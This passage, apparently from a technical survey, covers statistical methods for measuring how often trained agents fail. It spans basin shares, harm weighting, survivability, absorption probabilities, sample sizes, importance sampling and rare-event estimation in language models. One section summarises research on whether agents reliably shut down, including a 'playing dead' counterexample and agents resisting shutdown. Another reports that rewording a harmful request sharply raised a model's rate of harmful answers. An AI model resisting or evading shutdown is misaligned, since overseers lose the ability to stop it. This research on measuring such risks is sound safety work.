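The best measure depends mainly on how the disturbances arise. If a warehouse robot's disturbances are accidental bumps from passing trolleys, an evaluator can estimate their distribution. The unintended basin share under that distribution is the probability that a bump leads to unintended behaviour, which is what the operator needs to know. The smallest push that can cause such behaviour would be a poor guide on its own, because trolleys might almost never deliver it.

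A saboteur chooses the agent's state rather than drawing it from μ. In the ten-state example, a saboteur who can place agent A anywhere chooses state 9, and the agent fails every time. The size of the failure basin then makes no difference as long as it isn't empty. If the saboteur can move the agent by only a few places, the minimal shock determines whether the attack can succeed. A certificate that covers every state the saboteur can reach is better still.

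Real attackers often fall between the average and worst cases, because they have to search for starts that make the agent fail. The number of tests the best available search needs to find one is then a reasonable measure of the agent's resistance. For the cart-and-pole agent, that number is 63, rather than the 442 expected from the failure rate. Once one attacker publishes a failing start, others can copy it, so this resistance can vanish quickly.

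Halekotte and Feudel similarly argue that, for physical systems, the right stability measure depends on the disturbances, and that relative basin size alone can understate the risk from specific disturbances. It seems sensible to report both a basin share and the worst failures found, because neither can be calculated from the other.

The number of runs also matters. The cart-and-pole agent has a failure share of 0.00226, so the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 independent runs is 1 − (1 − 0.00226)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If a single failure would be a disaster, an operator with many robots has to treat even a small failure basin almost as if someone were choosing the starting states to cause failures.

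### Weighting basins by harm

The most common reason for preferring a worst-case measure is that failures aren't equally serious. The unintended basin share counts a late parcel and a crushed foot as one failure each. An evaluator can correct this by giving each attractor A a harm h(A), with 0 for intended behaviour, and calculating

expected harm per run = Σ_A S(A) h(A).

Suppose agent A's circling only delays a parcel, with a harm of 1, while agent C stands still in front of a fire exit, with a harm of 50. The expected harm is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for A and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for C, so A is now the better agent. The evaluator doesn't need exact harm values to conclude this. C's failure basin is a third the size of A's, so A is better whenever C's failure is more than three times as harmful.

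This formula has the same form as the one for average reward. If the evaluator sets the harm of every attractor, including the goal, to its shortfall in reward, 1 − r̄(A), the expected harm is 0.03 for A and B and 0.1 for C, which gives the same ranking as average reward. Harm weighting therefore adds nothing if the reward already measures harm correctly.

The practical advantage is that the evaluator can choose the weights after seeing how the agent fails. Designers have to choose a reward before training, when they may not have thought that a robot might block a fire exit. If the evaluator reports each basin's share separately, a hospital and a warehouse can apply different weights to the same results without new runs.

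The method requires more information than a success rate does. The evaluator has to identify the unintended attractors, estimate each one's basin separately, and place delays, damage and injuries on a common scale. People will disagree about that scale, but any choice between agents that fail in different ways already involves such a comparison, even if no one puts numbers on it.

Rare but severe failures are the hardest to include in an estimate of expected harm. A basin with a share of 0.00001 and a harm of 100,000 adds 1 to the expected harm, more than three times as much as agent A's loop, but 1,000 random starts would miss it about 99% of the time. Adversarial search is useful here. Once it has found one failing start, the evaluator can draw more starts around it, estimate the size of the basin, and reweight the results to μ.

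The formula also assigns the same harm to every run that ends in the same attractor, although the harm can depend on what happens along the way and how long the run lasts. For example, two robots may end up circling the same shelf, but one may have knocked over a ladder on the way there. An operator may also stop one robot after a minute and the other after a day.

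## Temporary harm, repeated disturbances and chance

Basin stability depends only on where a run ends, so a robot that hits someone and then parks in the loading bay as intended counts as a success. The usual calculation also assumes a single disturbance and no randomness, but a deployed robot may be pushed every few minutes and may choose some of its actions at random.

### Forbidden states on the way to the goal

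*Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) proposed a measure that covers the whole run. The evaluator divides the state space into allowed and forbidden states. *Survivability* at time t is the probability under μ that a run stays in allowed states from its start until t.

In the ten-state example, suppose state 1 is a blind corner where the robot could hit someone, so the evaluator forbids it. At time 0, nine of the ten starts are in allowed states. The runs from states 2 and 4 enter the corner after one step, and the run from state 3 enters it after two. Survivability is therefore 0.9 at time 0, 0.7 after one step, and 0.6 from the second step on. It can never rise, because a run that has entered a forbidden state no longer counts as surviving.

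The survivability of 0.6 includes the runs from states 7, 8 and 9, which avoid the corner but end in the loop. If the evaluator also forbids states 7 and 8, survivability falls to 0.3. The basin stability of the goal is 0.7, which is 0.4 higher because it includes the runs from states 1 to 4, where the robot visits the corner before reaching the goal. Hellmann and colleagues showed that survivability can't exceed basin stability if both use the same starts and every attractor in the allowed region is an intended one, because a run that ends anywhere else must leave the allowed region at some point.

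They choose between the two measures according to whether the forbidden region is "merely unpleasant" or "deadly". Basin stability is the right measure for an unpleasant region, where a short visit is acceptable. If the region is deadly, the system must never enter it, so survivability is the right measure. For example, a robot's run can still succeed if it rolls over a cable, but not if it injures someone, even if it then reaches the bay.

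A model of the global carbon cycle shows how much temporary harm basin stability can miss. For the settings used in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, every run eventually reaches a state with vegetation on land, so basin stability is 1. But 29.5% of runs start in or pass through a "dead zone" with almost no vegetation. The dead zone covers 19% of the possible states, so about 10.5% of runs start outside it and enter it later. Runs from the worst starting states spend about 37 steps there. Hellmann and colleagues point out that the model would stop being valid in such a state, because civilisation would have collapsed. A robot simulator has the same problem if it lets the robot drive on after a collision at which a real operator would stop it.

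Hellmann and colleagues also calculated both measures for each node of the 236-node Northern European grid. A run failed the survivability test if any node's frequency deviated by more than 5 units within about 18 seconds. The two measures had no significant correlation across the nodes, and the researchers concluded that long-run behaviour is a poor guide to transient behaviour. However, they disturbed frequencies by up to 5 units for survivability and up to 100 for basin stability, which may explain some of the mismatch.

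Survivability is often easier to estimate than basin stability, because the program can stop a run as soon as it enters a forbidden state and doesn't have to recognise attractors. One set of runs also gives the survivability at every time up to the end of the simulation. For realistic grids, Nauck and colleagues used a variation whose limits become stricter over time. An evaluator could similarly allow a robot to be a metre off course just after a push, but only ten centimetres off course ten seconds later.

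Survivability remains useful even if every run ends badly. In one model that Hellmann and colleagues tested, 16 neurons always end up firing in step, which represents an epileptic seizure, so the unintended basin share is 1 however the neurons are connected. Survivability gives the probability that they stay out of step until the next outside stimulus, and it was much higher for networks with a moderate number of connections than for those with few or many. An agent that always gets stuck within a week might likewise be acceptable if its operators restart it every night.

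### Constraints on how the agent reaches the goal

Survivability doesn't require a run to end in the intended attractor, but *constrained basin stability* does. Van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues (2016) defined it in *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* as the probability that a start lies in the basin of A and that its path to A satisfies a chosen constraint. The constraint might forbid a region, limit the system's speed, or cap a total such as the time taken or the damage done.

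If the constraint forbids state 1 in the ten-state example, the constrained basin stability of the goal is 0.3. The evaluator then doesn't have to forbid the loop separately. A success rate under a time limit is also a constrained basin stability, with the limit as the constraint.

Van Kan and colleagues applied a time limit to the same carbon model. They began at the state with vegetation, moved a random part of the land's carbon into the atmosphere, as huge wildfires might, and required the system to return within 90 time units. They varied α, the rate at which people remove carbon from the land. Ordinary basin stability stayed at 1 until α reached about 0.4, where the vegetated state stops being stable. Constrained basin stability, which counts only the runs that return within the time limit, fell steadily from 1 at α ≈ 0.02 to 0 at α ≈ 0.31. Between 0.31 and 0.4, every run recovered eventually,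 but none within 90 time units.

The decline therefore gave a warning long before the tipping point, which ordinary basin stability did not. How early the warning comes depends on the researchers' choice of a 90-unit limit. A longer limit would move the decline closer to 0.4.

### Surviving many disturbances

Suppose a robot recovers from a random bump with probability S. If the bumps are independent, come from the same distribution, and leave the robot enough time to recover in between, it survives k of them with probability

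Sᵏ.

With S = 0.99, the probability of surviving 100 bumps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The robot needs S ≈ 0.9999 to survive 100 bumps with probability 0.99.

The formula is too pessimistic if each robot gets the same bump every time. Suppose each robot works beside one trolley that always hits it in the same way, and 99% of these trolleys are harmless. A robot that recovers from its first bump then recovers from the rest, so 99% of robots recover from all 100 bumps.

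The formula underestimates the risk if the robot doesn't have time to recover between disturbances. Suppose the agent in the ten-state example rests at state 0, and each disturbance moves it up by one to six places. It recovers from any single disturbance, so S = 1. But if one disturbance moves it to state 6, and a second moves it up two places when it has only stepped back to state 5, it ends up in the loop. With at least three steps between disturbances, the agent always gets back to state 0 first, because the slowest return, from state 3, takes three steps.

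Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, call this waiting time the *independence time*. A continuous system usually never returns to its attractor exactly, so they define the time as follows:

1. Choose a small region around the attractor where the system's exact position hardly matters. The probability of recovering from the next disturbance must differ by at most ε from its value at the attractor, and a run that enters the region must stay in it until the next disturbance.
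2. Estimate the *finite-time basin stability* β(T), the probability that a disturbed system enters this region within time T.
3. Find the shortest T for which β(T) is within δ of the ordinary basin stability β. This is the independence time.

If successive disturbances are further apart than the independence time, the probability of staying in the basin through n of them is at least

(β − δ − ε)ⁿ.

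This is because each time the system starts in the region, it returns there before the next disturbance with probability at least β − δ − ε.

Schultz and colleagues tested this on the one-generator grid model with P = 1, α = 0.1 and K = 8, and found β = 0.9874. The independence time was about 60 time units for ε = 0.1 and about 100 for ε = 0.01. The model's linear recovery rate of 0.05 roughly accounts for the difference, since a small deviation takes ln 10 / 0.05 ≈ 46 time units to shrink tenfold. Linear stability therefore helps estimate how far apart disturbances need to be.

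For 100 disturbances spaced just over 100 time units apart, the simple formula gives a survival probability of 0.9874¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.28, while the guaranteed minimum is about 0.10. At a spacing of 60, the guaranteed minimum falls below 0.00001. It is so low because it subtracts ε for every disturbance. In simulations with a spacing of 100, the survival probability per disturbance was within 0.01 of β, so the simple formula is probably the better estimate when disturbances are rare.

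Neither formula is reliable when a disturbance arrives before the system has recovered from the previous one. In one simulation, no single disturbance could push the generator out of its basin, but disturbances every 0.1 time units soon did because the deviations added up. An evaluator who expects such frequent disturbances has to simulate the whole sequence, applying each disturbance to the state the agent has reached by then.

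### Absorption probabilities

When the policy or the environment involves chance, the same start can lead to different attractors. The evaluator then needs the *absorption probability*, the probability of ending in a given attractor from a given start.

Suppose there are finitely many states with fixed transition probabilities, which makes the closed-loop system a *Markov chain*. The evaluator treats each attractor as a single *absorbing state*, which the agent can't leave. All other states are *transient*, meaning that the agent eventually leaves them for good. Let Q contain the probabilities of moving from one transient state to another in one step, and R the probabilities of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. The absorption probabilities are

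H = (I − Q)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The entry of H for start s and attractor A is the probability that a run from s ends in A. The formula adds up the possible times of arrival: R covers runs that reach an attractor in one step, QR those that need two, Q²R those that need three, and the sum R + QR + Q²R + … equals (I − Q)⁻¹R. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) uses this standard result to analyse a language model that keeps revising its answer until a verifier accepts it.

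For example, suppose a robot at junction a goes to the loading bay or to junction b with equal probability. At junction b, it goes back to a or gets stuck, again with equal probability. Then

Q = [0, 0.5; 0.5, 0],  R = [0.5, 0; 0, 0.5],  H = [2/3, 1/3; 1/3, 2/3].

The rows are junctions a and b, and the columns of R and H are the bay and getting stuck. A robot that starts at a reaches the bay with probability 2/3. If it is equally likely to start at either junction, the unintended basin share is 0.5, the average of its chances of getting stuck from a (1/3) and from b (2/3). In a deterministic system every entry of H is 0 or 1, so H lists which basin each state belongs to.

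An evaluator can still estimate the share by sampling random starts and running the agent once from each. Because both the start and the steps are random, the fraction of runs that end in unintended regimes estimates the average absorption probability.

The *committor*, q(s), is a closely related quantity that gives the probability of reaching a set A before another set B from state s. It is 1 in A, 0 in B, and in every other state the average of q over the possible next states. If A and B are the only two attractors, the committor is the same as the absorption probability for A, but it is also defined when the system can later leave both sets. *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure* (2026) uses it for an ecosystem model in which random fluctuations can move the system between a background state and a bloom. The curve where q = 1/2 replaces the sharp basin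 boundary, since a run that starts there is equally likely to reach either state first.

### Why a basin share needs a time horizon

Suppose the agent can escape the loop in the ten-state example. At each step from state 7, 8 or 9, it has a 1% chance of jumping to the goal and otherwise moves as before. Every run eventually escapes, so the absorption probability for the goal is 1 from every start and the loop's eventual basin share is 0. But after 50 steps, about 60% (0.99⁵⁰) of the runs that began in state 7, 8 or 9 are still stuck.

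| Steps | Runs from states 7 to 9 still stuck | Share of all ten starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.002 |
| No limit | 0% | 0 |

The eventual share can also make an agent look much worse than it is. Suppose the loop is permanent again, but an agent at the goal has a 0.01% chance per step of slipping into it. Every run then eventually ends in the loop, so the unintended basin share is 1, but after 50 steps the share is only about 0.30, almost the same as without the slips. An evaluator therefore has to report a time horizon with the share. A sensible horizon is the time the agent will run before someone checks or restarts it, and a curve over several horizons is better.

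*Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* builds the horizon into the definition of a basin. At each step the run stops with probability ε, so it lasts about 1/ε steps on average. The *ε-committor* of a set A is the probability that the system is in A when the run stops. If the system starts in A, leaves with probability p per step and never returns, this is

ε / (1 − (1 − ε)(1 − p)).

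For the leaky loop, where p = 0.01, setting ε = 0.02 gives runs that average about 50 steps and a result of 0.67. This is higher than the 0.61 for exactly 50 steps because many runs stop early. With ε = 0.0001, runs average about 10,000 steps and the result falls to 0.01. As ε approaches 0 in a well-behaved deterministic system, the ε-committor becomes 1 inside the ordinary basin and 0 outside it. Estimating its average over μ takes one run of random length per start.

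The same distinction applies to language-model agents, which generate text partly at random. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a program that groups the steps in an agent's logs into states, counts the transitions between them, and fits an absorbing Markov chain. The chain gives the probability of success within d steps and the probability of eventual success. The researchers fitted a chain to half of the runs in each of seven controlled data sets, and the predicted success rate within d steps never differed from the rate in the other half by more than 0.053.

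The program's estimate of the probability of eventual success is less trustworthy if an agent can get stuck forever. The program adds 1 to every count to avoid probabilities of zero, so even a state that no recorded run left is assigned some chance of leading to success. A permanent loop would therefore appear escapable, and the estimate would be too high.

### Agents that eventually shut down

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, studied the related question of whether an agent that reliably reaches a safe state in one environment, such as being switched off, will also do so in a slightly different one. They chose shutdown because an agent that seeks power has a reason to avoid it. Safe states are absorbing, meaning that the agent can't leave them.

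The first result covers agents that earn almost the highest possible reward. Suppose every policy within ε of the optimum reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then, in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar if their states give similar rewards and similar actions lead to similar places.

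The result also requires that no other state in the new environment closely resembles a safe one. Gunter and colleagues show that the result can fail without this condition, using a counterexample they call "playing dead". They replaced the route to shutdown with a route to a state that looks almost the same, but that the agent can leave with a small probability. The two environments are nearly identical by their measure, yet no nearly optimal policy in the new one ever reaches a safe state.

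Their second result is closer to basin stability. It concerns one fixed policy whose action probabilities vary smoothly with a numerical description of the state, as in a language model. They measure its safety as the probability, over a distribution of starting states, that it eventually reaches a safe state. This is the basin stability of the safe states, extended to systems with chance. They suggest estimating it as basin stability is estimated, by drawing starting states and running the system from each until it settles. They prove that sufficiently small changes to the environment can lower this probability only gradually but can raise it suddenly.

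Both effects appear in the ten-state example if state 0 is shutdown. Suppose a change makes state 1 lead to state 9 with probability p. Runs from states 1 to 4 all pass through state 1, so the probability of eventual shutdown becomes 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls gradually from 0.7 as p increases. If a change instead gives runs in the loop any nonzero chance of moving to state 0, the probability jumps from 0.7 to 1.

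The guarantee is weak for agents that settle slowly. It limits the loss of safety per unit of change to

(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the transient states that can lead to safety. For the leaky loop, λ = 0.99 and the limit is 100 × 101 = 10,100. A change of one millionth could therefore lower the probability of shutdown by up to about 0.01. Larger changes can fall outside the guarantee altogether. Removing the 1% chance of escape makes the loop permanent, and the probability of eventual shutdown drops from 1 to 0.7.

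Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may resist shutdown or do harm before it shuts down. Their definition even counts an agent as safe if it has a tiny chance of shutting down at each step, however it behaves otherwise. But they leave the choice of safe states open, and one of their examples counts only shutdowns within five minutes of deployment. With that choice, an agent that resists for an hour and then shuts down counts as a failure.

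## How many runs an estimate needs

A basin share is estimated from a limited number of runs unless the state space is small enough to check every starting state. A few hundred runs are enough to measure a share near one half, but measuring a rare failure can take millions, which may be too many to complete if the agent is slow.

### Standard error and relative error

Let u be 1 if a run ends in an unintended regime and 0 otherwise, and let S be the true unintended basin share. The mean of u is S. Because u² = u, its variance is S − S², or S(1 − S). Variances of independent runs add, so the number of failures in N runs has variance NS(1 − S). Dividing that number by N divides its variance by N², and the square root gives the standard error of the estimated share:

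√(S(1 − S)/N).

The number of state variables doesn't appear in this formula, because each run contributes one yes or no however many numbers describe its starting state. Mapping a basin cell by cell, by contrast, becomes impractical as variables are added. Schultz and colleagues note that high-dimensional systems don't necessarily need more runs, although each run may take longer to settle.

The relative error is the standard error divided by S. When S is small, this is about 1/√(NS), where NS is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, however many runs that takes.

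| True share | Standard error, 500 runs | Relative error, 500 runs | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 4.5% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 13% | 900 |
| 0.01 | 0.0044 | 44% | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 141% | about 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000045 | about 4,500% | about 100 million |

As the share gets smaller, the absolute error shrinks but the relative error grows. An evaluator who only wants to know whether an agent fails in fewer than 5% of runs can use the absolute error. An evaluator who multiplies the share by a large harm to get the expected harm needs a small relative error, because if the share is estimated ten times too low, the expected harm is too.

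The formula also assumes independent starts. Suppose an evaluator tests 50 starts and nine slight variations of each. If the ten runs in a group always end the same way, the 500 runs contain no more information than 50, and the standard error at S = 0.5 is 0.071 instead of 0.022.

### After a clean record

If no run fails, the estimated share is 0, and putting 0 into the formula gives a standard error of 0 for any number of runs. The evaluator needs a different calculation. With a true share of S, the probability that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − S)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 and using ln(1 − S) ≈ −S for small S gives

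S ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

If none of n independent runs ends in the unintended behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its share is about 3/n. Ruling out a share of 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. An agent with a share of 0.001 would still pass this test about 5% of the time, so a developer who keeps retraining and retesting agents with that share would get a clean record by luck about once in 20 attempts, on average.

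*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this bound, which is the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures in N runs would still have a chosen probability. With a probability of 5%, the bound is about 4.7/N after one failure and 6.3/N after two. An evaluator needs about 4,700 runs to rule out a failure rate above 0.001 even if one run fails.

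### Comparing two agents

Suppose one agent has an unintended basin share of 0.02 and another has 0.03. With N runs each, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of

√((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97)/N) ≈ 0.221/√N.

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, two estimates differ significantly if they are more than 1.96 standard errors apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.01 = 2.80 × 0.221/√N gives N ≈ 3,800 runs per agent.

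If each run takes half an hour, the 7,600 runs take 3,800 hours. That is about 158 days if they run one at a time, or 38 hours if 100 run in parallel. Measuring a share of one in a million to within 10% would take 50 million hours, or about 5,700 years, with runs done one at a time.

Testing both agents from the same starts can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to compare them. If the worse agent fails from every start where the better one fails, the two differ on only 1% of starts, and about 780 shared starts are enough. Sharing starts doesn't reduce the number of runs if the agents' failures overlap only by chance.

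### Attractors that no run has reached

A sample can also miss whole attractors. In *Basins with Tentacles*, Zhang and Strogatz (2021) simulated a ring of 83 identical oscillators, each coupled to its two neighbours. In every stable state, the phases make a whole number of full turns around the ring. This winding number ranges from −20 to 20, so there are 41 stable states. None of the ten million random starts reached a state with a winding number of 9 to 20 in either direction, so the sample missed 24 of the 41.

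The estimates for the common states were still good. A state with winding number 6 has a share of about 0.0003, so a million starts reach it about 300 times, which gives a relative error of about 6%. The missing states hardly affect an estimate of the unintended basin share, because their basins are small. But a missing state matters if it is a severe failure, since an evaluator can't judge the harm of a behaviour no one has seen.

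Zhang and Strogatz knew from theory which states to look for. An evaluator of a trained agent usually has no such list, but can estimate the total share of all the attractors that the sample missed. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

unseen share ≈ n₁/N,

where n₁ is the number of attractors that exactly one run reached. To see why, set one run aside and compare it with the rest. It ended somewhere new only if no other run reached the same attractor. This is true of n₁ of the N runs, so the next run should end somewhere new about n₁/N of the time.

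For example, suppose that out of 200 runs of the warehouse robot, 150 reach the loading bay, 40 circle the same shelf, 7 stop in a corner, and the other 3 end in three different loops. Then n₁ = 3, and the next run has a probability of about 3/200, or 0.015, of ending in an attractor the evaluator hasn't seen.

This estimate doesn't measure how many attractors the runs missed or how bad they are. It can also be 0 when the runs have missed one. If an attractor has a share of 0.0005, a sample of 1,000 runs misses it about 61% of the time. The estimate also depends on which attractors the evaluator counts as the same. Treating the three loops as one behaviour, for example, would reduce n₁ to 0.

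### Stopping early and predicting outcomes

The simplest way to save time is to stop each run once its outcome is certain. A *trapping region* is a set of states that a run can't leave. When a run enters a trapping region with only one attractor, the program can record the outcome immediately. The certified regions that control engineers compute have this property. For a deterministic agent with finitely many states, the program can also stop when a run reaches a state that an earlier run visited, since both runs must end in the same attractor.

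If the half-hour runs reach a trapping region after five minutes on average, stopping them there cuts the comparison of two agents from 3,800 hours to about 630. Stopping early biases the estimate if runs can leave the region. For example, an evaluator might count a robot as successful once it comes within a metre of the bay, although some robots later drive away and get stuck.

Another option is to simulate some of the starts and train a classifier to predict the rest. *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks* (Shena, Kaloudis and colleagues, 2021) did this for the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection that can settle into either of two steady states. A neural network trained on random simulated starts predicted the correct attractor for about 97% of new starts when the basins had simple boundaries, but for only about 88% at a setting where the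 basins were finely mixed.

An accuracy of 97% is too low to measure a small basin. Suppose 1% of starts fail, and the classifier misclassifies 3% of the failing starts and 3% of the successful ones. It then predicts failure for 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 3.9% of starts, which is almost four times the true share, and making more predictions doesn't reduce this error.

An evaluator can remove the bias in three steps:

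1. Calculate the share of failures that the classifier predicts over a very large number of starts.
2. Simulate a fresh random sample of starts and find the average difference between the true outcome and the prediction.
3. Add this average difference to the predicted share.

The correction is also an estimate, and its variance per run is at most the classifier's error rate, here 0.03. Plain sampling has a variance of S(1 − S) per run, which is 0.21 for a share of 0.3. For that share, the corrected classifier needs about a seventh as many new simulations as plain sampling, not counting those used for training. For a share of 0.01, plain sampling has a variance of 0.0099, so this classifier could make the estimate worse. Classifiers therefore help most with large basins, which already take the fewest runs to measure.

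### Importance sampling

For rare failures, an evaluator can deliberately draw more of the starts that are likely to fail. This is called *importance sampling*:

1. Use a first batch of runs, or knowledge of the agent, to find out where failures occur.
2. Choose a distribution ν, called the *proposal*, that draws these starts often.
3. Draw new starts from ν, run the agent, and reweight the results to μ with the usual weights, μ(s)/ν(s).

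In the ten-state example, each failure has a weight of 1/30 when runs from uniform starts are reweighted to the operators' start distribution. Since 30% of those runs fail, the variance per run is 0.3 × 0.7/900 ≈ 0.00023. Plain sampling from the operators' distribution has a variance per run of 0.0099, so reweighting needs about 42 times fewer runs for the same accuracy.

Reweighting can't account for starts that the proposal never draws, and the estimate may still look precise. Suppose the evaluator knows only about states 7 and 8 and draws only those. Every run fails with a weight of 1/150, so the estimate is always 0.0067, with no spread. The true share is 0.01, but the evaluator can't tell from the results that a state is missing. If the proposal draws state 9 very rarely, the method is unbiased, but most estimates are too low and a few are far too high.

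A common safeguard is to draw some starts from μ. If these make up a fifth of the starts, no weight can exceed 5, so a single run can't dominate a large sample. Dietrich and colleagues use such a mixture to measure how many starting states fail, a problem very similar to estimating a basin share. They train a classifier to find the failing region but use it only to choose the proposal, so its mistakes make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

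In one test, Dietrich and colleagues used a quadrotor with twelve state variables, which had to keep its height within set limits for five seconds. A hundred million runs with plain sampling gave a failure share of about 0.0137. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, their method gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling. The improvement is small in practical terms because a million runs are already plenty for a failure this common. The classifier also missed some of the starting states that led to failure.

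The number of runs needed can fall much further if failures are concentrated on a few inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on mathematical word problems, each with about 100,000 variants that differ in names and numbers. For one model and problem, about 82% of the errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers first drew variants uniformly. Over several rounds, they raised the probability of drawing the values they found among the errors, and then they drew the final sample.

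In the best case, their method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. In another case, the reduction was only about fourfold. They left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed errors for a reliable estimate, so the results may not extend to the rarest failures. If a round finds no errors, their method has no data for updating its sampling distribution and leaves it unchanged.

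### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

A language model that samples its words at random can also occasionally fail on a prompt it usually handles correctly. The probability of such a failure is an absorption probability for one start, not a basin share. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Their method matched the results of plain sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 0.0001.

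The choice of prompt can affect an estimate far more than sampling error does. When Angell and colleagues reworded one harmful request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the same model rose from about 0.0000001 to 0.28. To estimate a share over all the prompts users might send, an evaluator therefore needs to run many different prompts rather than measure one very precisely.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) measured much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, and used the copy as the proposal. To check the results, they chose events whose probability they could calculate accurately in another way, such as a certain word appearing in a short text.

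For words with a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, plain sampling used over 800 times as much computing as their method, including the computing needed to train the copy. Their results for three words appearing in a given order show that the training isn't worthwhile for more common events. Both savings in the table are for estimates within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time.

| Probability of the event | Reduction in texts sampled | Reduction in total computing |
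|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 12 times | none (59 times more) |
| 0.0001 | 113 times | none (2.4 times more) |
| 0.00003 | 388 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.000006 | 1,020 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.000001 | 2,090 times | 35 times |

A method that reportedly needs fewer samples can therefore still need more computation in total. The estimates are also rough. With 128 texts per estimate, 95% of the results for single words rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value. Yang and colleagues warn that their checks can look good even if the copy never produces some of the texts that contain the event. This would be harder to notice for a real failure, because no one knows the true probability.

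### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* breaks one rare failure into several more common steps. Suppose a robot with slightly random movements ends up at the bottom of a stairwell in one run in a million. The stairwell is six metres from its route, and one in ten robots that stray a given number of metres goes on to stray one metre further. An evaluator could then proceed as follows:

1. Start 1,000 runs and save the complete state of each one that strays one metre.
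2. Start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, and save those that reach two metres.
3. Repeat this for each further metre, up to six.
4. Multiply the six fractions.

Each fraction is about 0.1, so the product of the six is about 0.000001. If the runs in each stage are independent, each fraction has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. Adding these errors for the six stages and taking the square root gives a relative error of about 23% from 6,000 partial runs. With 6,000 ordinary runs, the chance of seeing no failures would be more than 99%.

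*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes this fixed-level method for simulators that can save and restart a run, and notes that the product is unbiased if the samples are independent. In practice, many later runs descend from the same few early ones, so the true error can be larger than 23%. A saved state must also include the agent's memory.

If neither the agent nor its environment involves chance, every copy of a saved state repeats the same run, so the evaluator has to vary the starts instead. After each stage, the program discards the starts with the lowest scores, copies the others, and makes small random changes to the copies while keeping them above the threshold. It must accept or reject these changes in a way that preserves the probabilities under μ, or the estimate will be biased.

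In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied a version of this to small language models that always choose the most likely next word. They estimated how often random inputs lead to a particular word, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Because text is hard to change in small steps, they varied the model's internal activations instead, using a simplified distribution fitted to real activations. The estimate is biased if the fitted distribution doesn't match the real one. Their method was still often more accurate than an earlier one that tended to overestimate rare probabilities. Methods that searched for inputs directly often gave an estimate of zero.

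Many programs choose the thresholds during the run so that a fixed fraction of samples passes each one. *SCARCE* (2026) gives about 100,000 samples as typical for estimating a probability of 0.00001, compared with 10 million for plain sampling. It also notes that choosing thresholds during the run means the same samples determine both the threshold and the fraction that passes it, so the usual error formula for independent samples no longer applies.

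The progress score determines how much splitting helps. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested several scores in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), using a small model that writes children's stories. One opening led to a toxic story with a probability of about 0.0000124. Their program pauses at regular points and groups the unfinished stories by score. It copies stories in promising groups, drops some in crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so each group's total weight stays the same. They proved that the estimate is unbiased with any score.

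The method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling when it scored stories by the model's internal activations early on and by a toxicity rating later. It was less than half as efficient as plain sampling when it used the toxicity rating alone, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will become toxic. When the groups were random, 91% of the estimates were zero, and the other 9% had to be far too high for the average to be correct. Even with the best score, the estimates from about 14,000 stories varied by more than the probability itself. An evaluator should therefore first try the method on a failure common enough to count directly, and repeat the whole procedure several times before trusting it.

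## Why local tests miss most of a basin in high dimensions

Evaluators often test a trained agent by disturbing it slightly during normal operation and checking whether it recovers. These tests give good information about nearby states, but in a system with many variables, nearly all of a basin can lie much further from its attractor than the disturbances reach. The clearest evidence comes from a ring of oscillators. Two groups of researchers had measured its basins and got incompatible results.

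### A ring of identical oscillators

Take n identical oscillators in a circle, each coupled to its two neighbours. If θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, measured relative to their common rotation, then

dθᵢ/dt = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ).

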